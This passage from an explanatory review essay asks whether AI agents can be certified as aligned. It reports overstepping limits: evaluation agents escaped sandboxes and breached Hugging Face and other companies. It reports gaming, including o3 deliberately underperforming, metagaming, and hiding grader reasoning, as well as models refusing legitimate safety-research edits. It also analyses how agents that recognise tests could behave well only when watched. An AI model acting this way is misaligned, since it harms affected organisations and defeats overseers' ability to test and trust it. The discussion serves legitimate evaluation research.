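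This average hides large differences between behaviours. The general factor accounted for about 93 per cent of the variation in strategic deception (the square of their correlation, 0.963) but only about 1 per cent of the variation in self-preservation (correlation −0.113). A model's general score was therefore almost no help in predicting whether it would resist being shut down, which many people would particularly want a certificate of alignment to cover.

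The result is also limited as evidence about a single agent. Models that do well on some tests do well on others, but this could be because more careful developers train for all of them at once. More capable models also scored higher, and capability accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor among the 19 models Petrova and Burden could check. Every score came from a test scenario, and Petrova and Burden leave comparison with incident reports and user complaints to future work.

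### Forecasts checked against real use

A test has predictive validity if its results predict what happens later outside the test. For alignment, the best evidence so far comes from OpenAI. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called deployment simulation. The researchers take real conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply. A grader model counts how many replies contain each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about tool use, and the rate of each kind is the forecast. After release, the researchers apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model.

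The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they finalized their forecasts before looking at the actual rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. Where a rate had changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 comparable cases. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, got 7 of the 13 right. Across three model releases, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

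That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, and a forecaster can get a high correlation just by knowing which. Williams and colleagues therefore also compared their forecasts with a baseline that assumed each rate would stay the same as in the previous model. They had predicted that the simulation would beat this baseline overall, but it didn't. The simulation came closer to the actual rate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. An issuer would still care more about the 11, because that is where the previous model's record is misleading.

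The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A certifier who set a limit of 10 per 100,000 would have passed the model based on the forecast, then found it over the limit after release.

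Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated software and the real product. If the two had matched perfectly, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. Changes in what users asked for mattered much less. This is encouraging, because developers can copy their own software more easily than they can predict what people will type. But the comparison covers only successive versions of one product over a few months. Williams and colleagues warn that the forecasts might not hold if a model gained significantly different tools or powers.

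Outside testers don't have OpenAI's private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. On average, the forecasts were within about a factor of three of the real rates. The errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most relevant to agents, which include misrepresenting completed work and lying about tools. The coding agent's certificate requires the agent to report truthfully what it did, so old chats would be a poor guide to one of the main things the issuer needs to know.

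Better simulation may help with agents. Williams and colleagues also worked from about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, using a language model to imitate the tools' responses. When the imitator had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time and similar aids, another model mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5 per cent of the time, about as often as if it had guessed. Without those aids, the figure was 11.6 per cent. Such realism is probably necessary for good forecasts, but simulated sessions that look real could still give the wrong failure rate.

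Sheahan and Carroll also found possible evidence that traits go together. They ranked models by how often another model found anything wrong with their WildChat answers, then compared this ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates difficult scenarios about deception, resistance to oversight and other serious misconduct. For the 11 models in both rankings, 53 of the 55 pairs were in the same order. This may be because everyday chats reveal a general tendency that also governs behaviour when the stakes are high. But Petri's overall score may instead mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as made-up facts and poorly judged refusals, in which case the agreement is little evidence about serious misconduct. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right, and the same doubt applies to Petrova and Burden's general factor.

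### When agents reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents taking part in cybersecurity evaluations had broken into other organisations' systems. In these evaluations, developers ask a model to attack practice targets to find out how capable it is.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during ExploitGym, a set of 898 such exercises, agents got out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained some private data there and later gained full control of a research cluster at OpenAI. The agents were looking for answers to the exercises. An internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release was mainly responsible, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Fortune (2026) reported that a Hugging Face employee who worked on the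 company's investigation said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

This resembles CoinRun on a larger scale. "Solve the exercise" and "get an answer that the grader will accept" lead to much the same behaviour when the exercise is solvable and the answers are out of reach. The 898 exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93 per cent of the exercises that the agents discussed among themselves came from those 198. A test suite of solvable tasks would have had little chance of showing which of the two aims the agents were following. The same is true of the coding agent and the payroll file, so that agent's testers should include some tasks that can't be finished within the rules.

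But the incident doesn't fit Arvan's picture of a system that behaves perfectly until the decisive moment. OpenAI's later review found that, during a training run that contributed to the research model, agents had increasingly probed beyond the limits of their tasks and had communicated without permission. An OpenAI team had noticed some of this behaviour in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Smaller offences came before the breach, as one would expect if traits carry over between situations.

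Most of this history comes from OpenAI's own account. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

The incident gives less clear evidence about earlier assessments. OpenAI had tested the isolated environment and relied on it, but the agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about, so its assessment of the environment was wrong. OpenAI's account doesn't compare the research model's behaviour with any earlier forecast, so readers can't check a forecast against the outcome the way they can for calculator hacking.

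The incident does not refute a favourable assessment of ChatGPT, because the agents were running without many of the safeguards that OpenAI gives its customers. In a test built afterwards, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's production software and instructions. If the production version passed 1,000 tests without a failure, its failure rate would probably be below about 0.3 per cent. If the same model failed 100 times as often without the production safeguards, that rate could be as high as 30 per cent. A certificate that was accurate for the product would then be useless for judging the model in a research environment.

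The effect of such software may not carry over to other models either. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, tested three leading models with four sets of surrounding software and instructions. One set, designed to support checking the model's answers, raised one model's score for such support to the maximum and left another's unchanged.

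Some agents in the OpenAI incident found the others' messages, judged the activity unethical and declined to join. An observer who watched only those agents might have concluded that the whole system was behaving well.

The Anthropic cases began when a configuration error connected agents to the open internet during evaluations, according to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models then gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Mexico Business News reported in *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* that the models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model.

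Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six that were affected, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*. That is about one run in 23,500, which would give an agent about a 96 per cent chance of completing 1,000 independent runs without a breach. However, this rate is weak evidence of how the models behave when a real system is within reach, because that may not have been the case in most of the runs. Among runs where it was, the share of breaches could be much higher.

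The evidence had also been available for some time. The earliest incident happened in April, but Anthropic began its review only on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. People who evaluate how well a model attacks may not check what it attacked.

According to Mexico Business News, all three models wrongly assumed that they were still in a simulation. Inside a sealed environment, an agent that attacks only permitted targets behaves exactly like one that attacks anything it takes to be part of the exercise. Good behaviour in earlier sealed tests was therefore no evidence that the models would stop at the boundary if the seal failed. The breaches also don't show that the models would attack a system they recognised as real. The coding agent breaks its standard if it changes a live payroll system, even if it mistakes that system for a test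 copy.

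## Can a test expose an agent that behaves differently when tested?

The models in Anthropic's evaluations broke into real companies while wrongly assuming that they were still in a simulation. An agent can also recognise a test correctly. If it then behaves better than it would at work, its clean record misleads the issuer, even if the testers ran many tests on realistic tasks. The agent may break the standard at work on the same task it passed in testing.

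More tests of the same kind help little if the agent can usually tell that it is being tested. Suppose the coding agent recognises 99 per cent of its 1,000 test tasks as tests and keeps to the standard in all of those. Only about ten runs show what it does when it believes a task is real, and even if all ten are clean, they are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26 per cent on such tasks. If it recognises every test, even three million more runs wouldn't show how it behaves when it believes a task is real.

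### Incidental and strategic dependence

An agent's good behaviour can depend on features that appear only in tests, even if the agent has no concept of a test. Suppose every test task for the coding agent comes with a checklist that mentions the security checks, but the company's engineers never write such a checklist. An agent that relies on the checklist will leave the checks on in every test and sometimes switch them off in real work. This is incidental dependence, which is much like an ordinary failure to generalise.

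In strategic dependence, the agent notices signs that people are judging it and behaves well for that reason, perhaps because a bad result would stop its release.

Testers can expose incidental dependence on the checklist by removing it and seeing whether the agent's behavior changes. This may not expose a strategic agent, which might find another sign that it is being tested or stay careful whenever it is unsure. The issuer could then mistake its caution for robustness. But an agent that is careful whenever it is unsure will also be careful in much of its real work, so it is dangerous mainly when it is confident that nobody is testing it.

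Igor Santos-Grueiro simulated both kinds of dependence in *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models*. His agents cross a ten-by-ten grid to reach a goal and must avoid lava. Blue guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in the layouts that represent real use.

A robust agent avoids the lava with or without guardrails. A cue-dependent agent relies on the guardrails and fails when they are missing. A conditional agent also tries to finish in as few steps as possible, so it takes the safe path when it sees guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. Santos-Grueiro notes that this doesn't require anything like human intent, only a simple link between the guardrails and the choice of path.

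In 100,000 test runs, the robust agent failed 0.009 per cent of the time and the conditional agent 0.008 per cent. In the layouts that represent real use, the robust agent failed 0.024 per cent of the time and the conditional agent 48.4 per cent. An issuer who applied the usual statistics to the conditional agent's test record would have put its failure rate below about 0.014 per cent, when the rate in those layouts was more than 3,000 times as high.

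### What the theorem assumes

Santos-Grueiro's theorem generalises this example. It has three assumptions:

1. Testers see the agent's behaviour only in a finite set of situations.
2. The agent can make its behaviour depend on a signal z that carries some information about whether it is in a test.
3. There are two hypotheses about the agent, θ and θ′, that imply the same behaviour in every tested situation but different behaviour in some others.

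It follows that no behavioural test confined to those situations can tell which hypothesis is true. The proof looks at how likely the test is to produce any particular record:

P(record | θ) = Σ_z P(z | test) × ∏ᵢ [P(inputᵢ | history) × π_θ(responseᵢ | history, inputᵢ, z)].

At each step, the tester sends an input with some probability, and the agent gives a response with probability π_θ. The probability of the whole record is the product of these probabilities over all the steps, averaged over the signals the agent might receive. The tester's part of this formula is the same under both hypotheses, and by the third assumption, so is the agent's part. Each possible record therefore has the same probability under θ as under θ′, so reading the record doesn't help the tester tell them apart.

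The proof is short because the third assumption already contains most of the conclusion. Under that assumption, two hypotheses agree under test and differ elsewhere, so a finite test can't tell them apart even if the agent can't recognise tests, as with the two rules about the payroll file. More troublingly, if behaviour can depend on z, the agent could behave differently on the same task when only the signal has changed.

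So the theorem leaves open how likely training is to produce an agent that behaves well only when tested, and a clean test record can't settle that. Santos-Grueiro doesn't present the theorem as a universal impossibility result. He replies to the objection that training favours simple behaviour and would weed out an extra condition like "unless nobody is testing me". Researchers can deliberately train models to behave conditionally, and he did so with ordinary methods and about 1,500 examples, which shows that such models are easy to make. But he directly rewarded the model for behaving differently when tested, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often a developer would produce one by accident.

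A model's training history may be better evidence on this point. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *we need 3rd party training run assessments* that tests of the finished model won't be enough to detect scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Apollo wants outsiders to examine versions saved during training, the reward signals and the developer's response to warning signs. It intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in the demand for them.

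### How much can a faint clue matter?

An agent can't act on information it doesn't have. From this principle, Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how much behaviour in tests and in use can differ. Let V be the largest difference between the probability of any behaviour in tests and its probability in use. Let I be the information that the agent's surroundings give it about which of the two it is in, when both are equally likely beforehand. Then

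V ≤ √(2I).

I is measured in nats, which are based on natural logarithms. An agent that always knows whether it is being tested has ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. An agent with no information about whether it is being tested must behave the same way in both settings, so a perfectly realistic test would reveal its real tendencies.

However, because of the square root, even a little information can allow a large difference in behaviour. If I is 0.005 nats, less than 1 per cent of full knowledge, V can be as large as √0.01, or 0.1. That is a huge difference for a catastrophic act that should happen less than once in a million tasks. To guarantee a difference no larger than one in a million, testers would have to reduce I to half a trillionth of a nat.

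The bound overstates the danger for acts that never happen in tests. A difference of 0.1 is possible for common behaviour, such as an act the agent performs in 45 per cent of tests and 55 per cent of real tasks. If the agent never does something in tests, then with 0.005 nats it can do it in at most about 1.4 per cent of real tasks. For example, suppose 1.4 per cent of the company's tasks involve a live connection to its bank, and the testers never provide one. If the coding agent sees the connection, it knows the task is real. If it doesn't, it learns almost nothing. Averaged over all tasks, it gains about 0.005 nats. An agent that leaks data only when it sees the connection would pass every test, then leak data about 14,000 times in a million real tasks.

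If each gridworld layout either has guardrails or doesn't, the guardrails carry about 0.22 nats of information. The difference in failure rates can then be at most 0.66, and for the conditional agent it was 0.48.

An issuer can't simply measure I and put an upper bound on a certificate. If a model can tell tests from real use, its success gives a lower bound on I. An upper bound would require ruling out every clue the agent might use, including those no tester has noticed.

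### How well do models recognise tests?

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 language models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the user seemed to have a real problem to solve. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The researchers calculated the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting half. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

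The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better than that company's older ones. An AUROC of 0.89 means that, at some cut-off, the model flags tests at least 53 percentage points more often than it flags real conversations. An agent that used this cut-off to decide when to behave could break its standard at least 53 percentage points more often in use than in tests.

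These figures depend on how the researchers chose the transcripts and questions. Every model that judged the conversations rated those written by Claude models as more like real use, and which model wrote a transcript explained about 11 per cent of the variation in scores. Questions that worked well on one model could do little better than chance on another. The conversations also came from public sources, which probably differ from any one company's real traffic. A more basic problem is that the method assumes the models answer honestly, and Li and colleagues report that neither they nor earlier researchers have tested this assumption. A model could hide its ability to spot tests by deliberately answering badly.

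Williams and colleagues at OpenAI found an even sharper contrast between tests and real use. They asked GPT-5.2, in a fresh session, to classify whole conversations it had produced earlier. They also used separate sessions of GPT-5.2 to search its written reasoning from those conversations for statements that it was in an alignment test and for "metagaming", which is reasoning about graders, rewards or oversight that are not part of the task as presented.

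| What the researchers measured in GPT-5.2 | Conventional alignment tests | Real ChatGPT use |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| Reasoning contains metagaming | 61.9–76.0% | 0.12% |

The model recognised ordinary capability tests just as easily, mostly from obvious features such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests involved homework or users informally trying out what it could do.

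The gap between the first two rows matters because a model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it otherwise. A model may also recognise a test and not mention it. Li and colleagues describe work in which models that don't write out their reasoning mentioned tests less than 1 per cent of the time, but didn't obviously behave as if they were unaware. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from deployment prompts using the internal activity of each of six models. How often a model mentions tests is therefore a minimum estimate of how often it recognises them.

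### Recognition that nobody trained for

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on OpenAI's research blog, offers evidence on the question that the theorem leaves open. It examines part of the training of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. In this stage, before its safety training began, o3 learned by trial and error to do better on difficult tasks. The model mentioned alignment testing in its written reasoning in 2 per cent of alignment tests at the start of the stage and 20.6 per cent at the end, although the training included no tasks of that kind. In capability tests, the figure stayed at zero.

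The developer's safety training can have a similar effect. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), its published report on the model and its tests, reported that the model's stated awareness of tests rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Hobbhahn of Apollo Research attributed this mostly to alignment training. He also described an attempt to prevent the effect in a small training run by first removing every example in which the model mentioned being evaluated, but awareness still rose.

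A model can therefore learn to recognise tests without its developers intending it. Evidence that models also act on this recognition comes from experiments in which researchers changed the models' reasoning. When Apollo Research and OpenAI removed a model's remarks that it might be in a test, covert misbehaviour became more common. It became less common when they inserted such remarks into reasoning that hadn't contained any. This suggests that the tests had made the models look better than they were. Hobbhahn adds that recognition didn't account for all of the good behaviour, though a model may still have recognised the test after the remarks were removed, without this showing in its reasoning.

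Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model look better. In one scenario Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe, the model learns that scoring above a certain threshold will block its release. Between the end of the training stage they studied and o3's release, the share of runs with metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent, and the share in which the model deliberately did badly rose from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent. A model may also work out that it is in an alignment test and wrongly conclude that it should follow a harmful instruction. An issuer therefore can't correct for test recognition by subtracting a fixed amount from every good result.

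Good behaviour might also depend on whether the agent thinks anyone is watching, rather than whether it thinks the task is a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya give the example of a customer whose strict rules about storing data could lead a model to conclude that nobody is likely to review its actions. The coding agent might keep to its standard in tests and at most companies, but break it at a company that keeps no logs.

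### Building tests that look like work

The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tried this with four models from 2025: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company, and its tasks gave it chances to sabotage safety research. Another model played the users and made up the tools' responses.

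The researchers started from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating scenarios, and found that its conversations could be unrealistic, with suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake responses. They therefore studied the requests that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, sends to the company's servers, and copied its tools and instructions. To check the result, they summarised tasks from records of their own staff's work with Claude Code and ran the same tasks in the simulation. They then showed the Claude models pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked which was more likely to come from a test.

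Most of the models did worse than chance. The best, the early version of Opus 4.5, was right 62 per cent of the time. Souly and colleagues regard the two sets as nearly indistinguishable. But if a model ranks transcripts consistently, 62 per cent corresponds to an AUROC of 0.62, which allows a difference in behaviour of at least 13 percentage points. A model that is consistently wrong is also detecting some difference between the sets, even if it mislabels them.

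The models could still pick out the simulated tasks that offered opportunities for sabotage, often because the stakes were so high. Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish test awareness that comes from the environment, such as from fake tool responses, from awareness that comes from the task itself. Better simulation reduces the first kind, but the second may be unavoidable. Someone who finds a payroll password in an otherwise dull folder may well suspect a trap, and a capable agent could too. Souly and colleagues argue that this suspicion does no harm if the agent meets the same tasks in real use, since it would be equally suspicious there. Their argument doesn't cover tasks that seldom or never come up in real use, which include many of the most dangerous ones.

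Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage. The early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7 per cent of cases without written reasoning and 17.1 per cent with it, compared with 26.5 and 36.3 per cent for Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 never mentioned this, but the institute couldn't read its reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that their tests could have missed a model that sabotages research only when highly confident that nobody would catch it.

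An average such as 62 per cent does not measure high confidence. In the example of the live bank connection, the clue would raise a model's AUROC only from 0.5 to about 0.507. A tester would probably attribute that increase to chance, yet the agent would be certain that the task was real every time it saw the connection.

Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with the simulated safety research in these tests, and both also refused a request in real work. A researcher at the institute asked Sonnet 4.5 to help edit transcripts so that models would mistake a test for real use. It refused until the researcher explained why the work was important. The early Opus 4.5 refused even after reading the explanation. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that the models did not refuse in the tests simply because they were being tested.

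Realism can also backfire when a model's beliefs are out of date. Hobbhahn describes a scenario about the successor to OpenAI's o4-mini. The model rejected any successor other than GPT-5, so his team had to change the whole scenario to match.

### Tests made from real use

Deployment simulation avoids much of this work by starting with real conversations. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 showed signs of recognising a test about as often in simulated conversations as in real ones. The rates differed by no more than a factor of 2.6 on any of the three measures in the table. When asked directly, it would therefore have classified at most about 14 per cent of the simulated conversations as tests. An agent that behaves well only when it recognises a test would misbehave detectably in the rest if they offered enough opportunities.

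But in that comparison, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. A new model tested before release has to continue conversations that an older model began, and it might detect that the earlier replies don't sound like its own. Li and colleagues tried using a different model to rewrite up to the last nine messages of each conversation, but the conversations still carried traces of the model family that originally wrote them. This is probably a minor problem for a company that tests one GPT model on another's conversations, and a bigger one for an outside tester who has to use whatever conversations are public.

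Making the conversations realistic doesn't reduce the number needed to catch a rare failure. Old conversations also can't show what an agent does with new powers. If the coding agent is the first at the company with access to the payroll system, no record of earlier work will include that access.

If testers connect an unreleased agent's tools to live systems, the agent may cause the harm they want to forecast, but if they simulate those systems, the agent may realize it is being tested. In the simulated coding sessions that Williams and colleagues built, the simulator could run commands in a copy of the code but could only read from network services, so an agent might eventually notice that its changes to outside systems never took effect.

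### Suppressing the recognition itself

Testers who have access to a model's weights can try to stop it from recognising the test. They look for patterns in its internal activity associated with suspicion or fakery, weaken them, and run the test again. Hobbhahn reports that when Anthropic weakened some of these patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) also reports that changing such patterns affects behaviour relevant to safety.

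This could be very useful to an issuer, because a large change in behaviour is a warning that the original test results were too favourable. If nothing changes, the issuer learns less, since the testers may have weakened the wrong pattern or only part of the right one. The altered model is also not the one the company will use, and the alteration itself may cause some of the extra misbehaviour. Hobbhahn says questions about cause and effect remain.

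A developer could instead train the model not to think about tests. Hobbhahn worries that any such remedy might make the model's recognition of tests less visible without making it less common. Schoen and Nitishinskaya share this concern because a model that loses reward whenever it mentions graders may learn to leave them out of its written reasoning and still take them into account. In a scenario where o3 had an incentive to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent of runs between the end of the training stage they studied and the model's release, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. In March 2026, the researchers were still working on a way to tell whether the model had learned to be honest about the log or had learned to stop mentioning the grader.

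## Is it provably impossible to certify alignment?

Several recent papers prove that no single procedure can correctly sort every possible system into aligned and misaligned. They claim to show that an issuer therefore can't replace tests, which can mislead, with a proof. But a certificate only requires proving something useful about one particular agent, and these results leave open whether that is possible.

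### Sound, complete and fast

Programmers can prove from the way a sorting program is built that it will put any list in order, so they don't have to rely only on tests. Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, asks whether such a guarantee is possible for alignment.

Agarwal's main theorem is that no procedure for certifying alignment can be sound, complete and tractable at once if it must cover every possible input. A sound procedure certifies no misaligned system and a complete one certifies every aligned system, in both cases within a stated tolerance. A procedure is tractable if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

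Giving up one of the three makes the other two achievable, at least for simple networks. A procedure that works through every case can be sound and complete, but it may take far too long. A fast procedure can be sound if it covers only a bounded set of inputs. A fast score based on human approval can be applied to any system, but it will pass some misaligned ones.

The first version of the paper, from March 2026, based its argument on three barriers. The May 2026 revision, retitled *No Certificate for Alignment*, uses two. Both versions are preprints.

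The barrier that disappeared concerned internal goals. Swapping two neurons in a network, along with their connections, changes the internal activity but leaves every output the same. Agarwal claimed that two networks with the same output for every input could still differ in alignment, because they might behave differently once conditions changed. But networks that agree on every input also agree when conditions change. The supporting evidence, including the CoinRun experiment, came from systems that behave alike in training but differently elsewhere. The first version also assumed that alignment depends only on what a system computes, so two systems that compute the same thing can't differ in alignment. The conditions of its main theorem therefore contradicted each other.

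### What Rice's theorem rules out

One of the two remaining barriers is computational. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given property that depends only on what it computes. The theorem applies to any such property that some programs have and others lack.

The revision gives the example of a simple classifier that compares a score with a threshold. The classifier is aligned if the threshold is 0.04 but not if it is 0.06. A more complicated version illustrates the reasoning behind Rice's theorem. In this version, each input consists of a score and a serial number n. The classifier first runs another program, M, for n steps. It then uses the threshold 0.04 if M is still running and 0.06 if M has stopped.

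This classifier is aligned on every input only if M never stops. A procedure that could judge every such classifier could therefore tell, for any program M, whether it ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

However, the theorem doesn't rule out proofs about particular classifiers. If M is a loop that plainly never ends, anyone can prove that the classifier built on it is aligned. Rice's theorem also applies to the property "puts every list in order", so no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it sorts correctly. Programmers have still proved many sorting programs correct. An issuer can avoid certifying misaligned systems by using a sound procedure that sometimes returns "don't know", though some aligned systems will go without a certificate. Developers who want a certificate then have a reason to build systems that are easier to check.

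The theorem also assumes programs with no limit on memory or running time. Agarwal's first version applied it to transformers, the type of network behind current language models, under idealised conditions such as unlimited numerical precision. The revision acknowledges that deployed language models fall outside the theorem. They accept inputs of limited length and calculate with limited precision, so in principle somebody could check every input. In practice, there are far too many to check. A model that reads up to 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has about 10^500,000 possible inputs.

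An agent comes closer to meeting the theorem's assumptions than a model alone does, although its computers are still finite. The coding agent can write a program, run it and save the results, so a question about everything it might run is a question about nearly arbitrary programs.

Some researchers think finiteness could get around undecidability. Melo and colleagues argued in *Scientific Reports* in 2025 that developers could do this by building only AI systems that are guaranteed to halt. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that this helps with only one system at a time. An algorithm can check any fixed finite system by exhaustive search, although the search may take too long to be practical. But no algorithm can decide whether a property holds across all finite systems, as the mathematician Boris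 Trakhtenbrot showed in 1950. Gumbau Mezquita therefore concedes the case that matters for the coding agent, because its certificate covers one version with a fixed set of tools.

### Networks that are hard to check

Rice's theorem doesn't apply to an ordinary neural network that takes an input of fixed size and gives an answer after a fixed number of steps. But checking such a network can still be very slow.

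Many networks use a simple kind of neuron that passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Once we know which neurons are passing on their input and which are giving zero, the network reduces to a linear formula, and a computer can quickly check whether that formula breaks a simple rule. The difficulty is that 50 neurons could have as many as 2⁵⁰, or about a quadrillion, combinations of these two states.

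In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that this kind of verification is NP-complete. Once somebody has found an input that breaks the rule, it is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds one, or shows that none exists, in a reasonable time. Most computer scientists believe there is no such method.

This result concerns the worst case. Verification tools can often rule out many combinations at once, and Agarwal describes them as practical for moderately sized networks and for restricted kinds of rules. Großmann cites an even stronger hardness result for a simplified type of transformer, but notes that none of these results shows that every restricted system or alignment property is hard to verify.

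For the coding agent, writing down the rule may be harder than checking it. A verifier can work with a rule like "this output never exceeds 10", but nobody has a comparable formula for "reports truthfully what it did". Agarwal thinks alignment inherently lacks a formal target because human values resist complete formalisation, and calls the claim that a system is "99% aligned" empty without such a target. The impossibility theorem assumes that somebody has already solved this problem.

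### Finitely many queries

The other barrier in the revision concerns evidence. A tester can ask only finitely many questions, while the possible inputs have no limit.

Classifiers with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on scores between those values. A tester who asks about a million scores outside that gap can't tell which classifier is aligned, but a single question about 0.05 would settle it. The barrier therefore applies to every finite test only if the systems are more flexible than a classifier with one threshold. Agarwal assumes that a system's behaviour can change on any finite set of inputs while staying the same everywhere else. Then, for any finite set of questions, some misaligned system answers all of them as an aligned one would. The theorem on agents that recognise tests has the same structure.

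This barrier applies only to a verifier who relies on outputs. Somebody who opens the classifier and reads the number 0.04 knows how it will treat each of infinitely many scores. A finite set of weights likewise fixes a network's output for every input, just as the short text of a sorting program fixes what it does with every list. This rebuts the argument in Agarwal's first version that the barrier extends to verifiers that read weights because a fast procedure can look at only a finite amount of evidence.

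In one example from the revision, Agarwal trained a small network and used its weights to certify its behaviour on up to 49 per cent of the safe region. The certified area contains infinitely many inputs, so no finite list of questions and answers could have given the same guarantee.

The trained network was right at only 95 per cent of the points on a grid, so it may well break the rule in parts of the region, and a sound method has to leave those parts out. The result therefore doesn't show that proof can reach only about half of a network's behaviour. It is also weak evidence about language models, which are far larger and have to meet much vaguer standards.

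### Two queries for infinitely many environments

Under different assumptions, a very short test can be enough. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) set out to design an alignment test for robots, similar to a driving test, with as few questions as possible. Their paper, *Value Alignment Verification*, was peer-reviewed and accepted at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

They first show that no finite number of observations can prove exact alignment if a tester can only watch an agent act and assumes nothing about how it chooses. An agent that picks its actions at random might happen to choose correctly every time.

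They then assume that the agent is rational, which means that it always chooses whatever best serves some fixed reward function, a rule that gives each state of the world a number. The agent is aligned to within ε if

V*(s) − V(s) ≤ ε for every state s,

where V*(s) is the most reward, by the human's reckoning, that anyone could collect starting from s, and V(s) is what the agent collects. Later rewards count for less than immediate ones.

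A tester can infer a lot from a few answers if the agent is rational. In one example, a robot crossing an island gains 50 points for reaching the goal, and loses 1 point for each ordinary square it visits and 50 for each water square. Two questions are enough to verify any rational robot whose values depend only on these three kinds of square. The tester asks whether the robot prefers going to the goal over visiting more ordinary squares, and whether it prefers ordinary squares over water.

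Their most striking theorem covers infinitely many environments with two queries. The tester scales the human's ratings from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. Suppose the company's ratings are 0 for a leak of the payroll file, 1 for a properly finished task, and 0.99 for an unfinished task that the agent reports honestly. In each test environment, the agent can stay in its current state or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability α and otherwise to the worst.

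In one environment, the tester sets α slightly below the human's rating of each state, so the agent should stay. In the other, α is slightly above it, so the agent should gamble. The margin is

δ = ε(1 − γ)/2,

where γ says how much a reward counts if it arrives one step later. With ε = 0.02 and γ = 0.9, the margin is 0.001. An aligned agent with an unfinished task should therefore refuse a 98.9 per cent chance of finishing properly, with a leak otherwise, and accept a 99.1 per cent chance. If it does both, its own rating of an unfinished task must lie between 0.989 and 0.991.

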